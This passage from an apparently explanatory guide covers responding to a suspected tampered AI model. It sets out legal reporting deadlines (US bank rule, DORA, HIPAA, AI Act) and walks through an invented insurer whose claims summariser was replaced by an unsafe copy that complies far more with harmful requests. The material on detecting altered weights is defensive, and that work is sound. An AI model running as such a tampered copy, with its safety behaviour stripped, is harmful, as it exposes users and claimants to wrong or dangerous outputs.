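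The next step is to notify the supplier and the authorities. The legal deadlines may already be running by then, so someone should start working out on the first day which ones apply. The last step is to review decisions that relied on the model, starting with those that could have harmed someone.

### Reporting deadlines and what starts each clock

The main rules differ in what counts as an incident and in when the time starts to run.

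| Rule | What must be reported | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank incident rule | A security incident that causes actual harm and is reasonably likely to disrupt important operations materially | The bank determines that such an incident has occurred | 36 hours, to its main federal regulator |
| DORA | A major technology incident at a financial firm | The firm becomes aware of the incident, then classifies it as major | First notice within 4 hours of classification and 24 hours of awareness; an update within 72 hours of the first notice; a final report within a month of the update |
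| HIPAA | A breach of unsecured patient information | The provider discovers the breach, or would have with reasonable diligence | 60 days at most to tell patients, and also the health department if 500 or more are affected |
| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | The provider or deployer becomes aware of the serious incident | 15 days at most for the provider; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

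Organisations must report smaller HIPAA breaches to the health department no later than 60 days after the end of the calendar year. Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the authorities.

None of these rules requires an organisation to report an unsafe copy merely because it has found one. A bank that found one in a test system before anyone used it would probably have nothing to report. US rules also require a bank's technology supplier to warn the bank of security incidents that materially disrupt the supplier's services for four hours or more. A supplier whose altered model kept running smoothly might not have to warn the bank, so the bank needs a contract term that requires it to do so.

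Suppose an organisation finds a mismatch at 09:00 on Monday and concludes at 09:00 on Wednesday that an unsafe copy has disrupted an important service and exposed personal records. A US bank would have until 21:00 on Thursday to report the incident. An EU bank that classified the incident as major at 09:00 on Wednesday would have until 13:00 that day, because DORA allows four hours when a bank classifies an incident more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. A US hospital would be safest counting its 60 days from Monday, or earlier if it had ignored previous warnings.

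The bank rule gives a bank some time to investigate, because the deadline for reporting runs only from when the bank concludes that a reportable incident has occurred. Delaying an investigation is riskier under HIPAA, which applies a test of reasonable diligence. Under either rule, a dated record of what staff knew at each stage would help the organisation justify when it reported.

Other deadlines may apply. US states that have adopted the insurance commissioners' model law on data security generally give insurers about 72 hours to report certain cybersecurity events. The EU's data protection law sets a 72-hour limit for reporting many breaches of personal data. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending that limit to 96 hours.

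### A mismatch in the insurer's claims summariser

Suppose the invented insurer has replaced its summariser's third-party file with a version it compressed itself, and now checks the file's digest every Monday. One Monday at 09:00, the digest does not match the expected value, and nobody has recorded a change.

The insurer isolates the summariser, and staff read the claims files in full, which costs an extra $6,000 a day. It earlier guessed that an unsafe copy in this system could cause a $2 million loss. If a day's isolation would prevent half of that loss, it is worth the cost whenever the chance of an unsafe copy is above 0.6%:

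$6,000 ÷ (0.5 × $2 million) = 0.6%

With the evidence safely copied, the investigators consider three explanations.

| Evidence | Corrupted file | Harmless conversion | Unsafe copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the master copy | A few damaged blocks or a missing end | Most of the file differs, perhaps in another format | Many weights differ, perhaps in the same format |
| Server logs | Disk errors and no new file | An engineer or update program wrote the file | An unexpected account wrote it, or the entry is missing |
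| Repeating the conversion | Does not reproduce the file | Reproduces it exactly with the same software and settings | Does not reproduce the file |
| Harmful requests | Normal or garbled answers | About the same compliance as the approved model | Usually much higher compliance |

An engineer says she compressed the model again on Friday with newer software. The investigators repeat the compression from the developer's verified release, on the same machine with the same settings. If they get an identical file, they can rule out an unsafe copy. The insurer is still using an unapproved version, so it should restore the old one or assess the new one. It should also find out how one person could install it alone. If the file was instead corrupted, the insurer can install a fresh copy and replace the disk, but it should check whether any recent summaries were garbled.

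Suppose that no engineer changed the file and the investigators can't reproduce it. They send 200 harmful requests to the suspect file and to the approved version on an isolated machine. The approved version complies with 38% and the suspect file with 91%, a gap far too large to be chance. The logs show that a contractor's account installed the file on Thursday night, but the contractor denies it.

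The logs may be unreliable if an intruder used the account, so the insurer reviews every claim since the previous Monday's successful check. At 200 claims a day, that is 1,000 claims in five working days. If the insurer checked only once a year, it could have had to review as many as 50,000.

The insurer refused or reduced 100 of the 1,000 claims, and staff reread all of those without looking at the summaries. They also reread a random sample of 300 of the other 900. At 20 minutes per file, rereading all 400 takes about 133 hours. If none of the 300 contains a serious error, the insurer can be 95% confident that no more than seven of the 900 do.

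Whether the insurer has to notify anyone depends mainly on whether an intruder stole the contractor's account. The summariser could only read files and write summaries for staff, so the unsafe copy may have disclosed nothing. But an intruder using the account might have been able to read medical reports. That access could require the insurer to report to a state insurance regulator in the US, or make the incident major under DORA if the summariser supports a critical service. HIPAA would matter if the company is a health insurer, but generally not if it sells only car insurance. The AI Act's reporting duty probably wouldn't apply, because summarising claims is not normally a high-risk use.

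If the review shows that a faulty summary led to a wrong refusal, the insurer should reopen the claim, pay what it owes and tell the claimant why the decision has changed.
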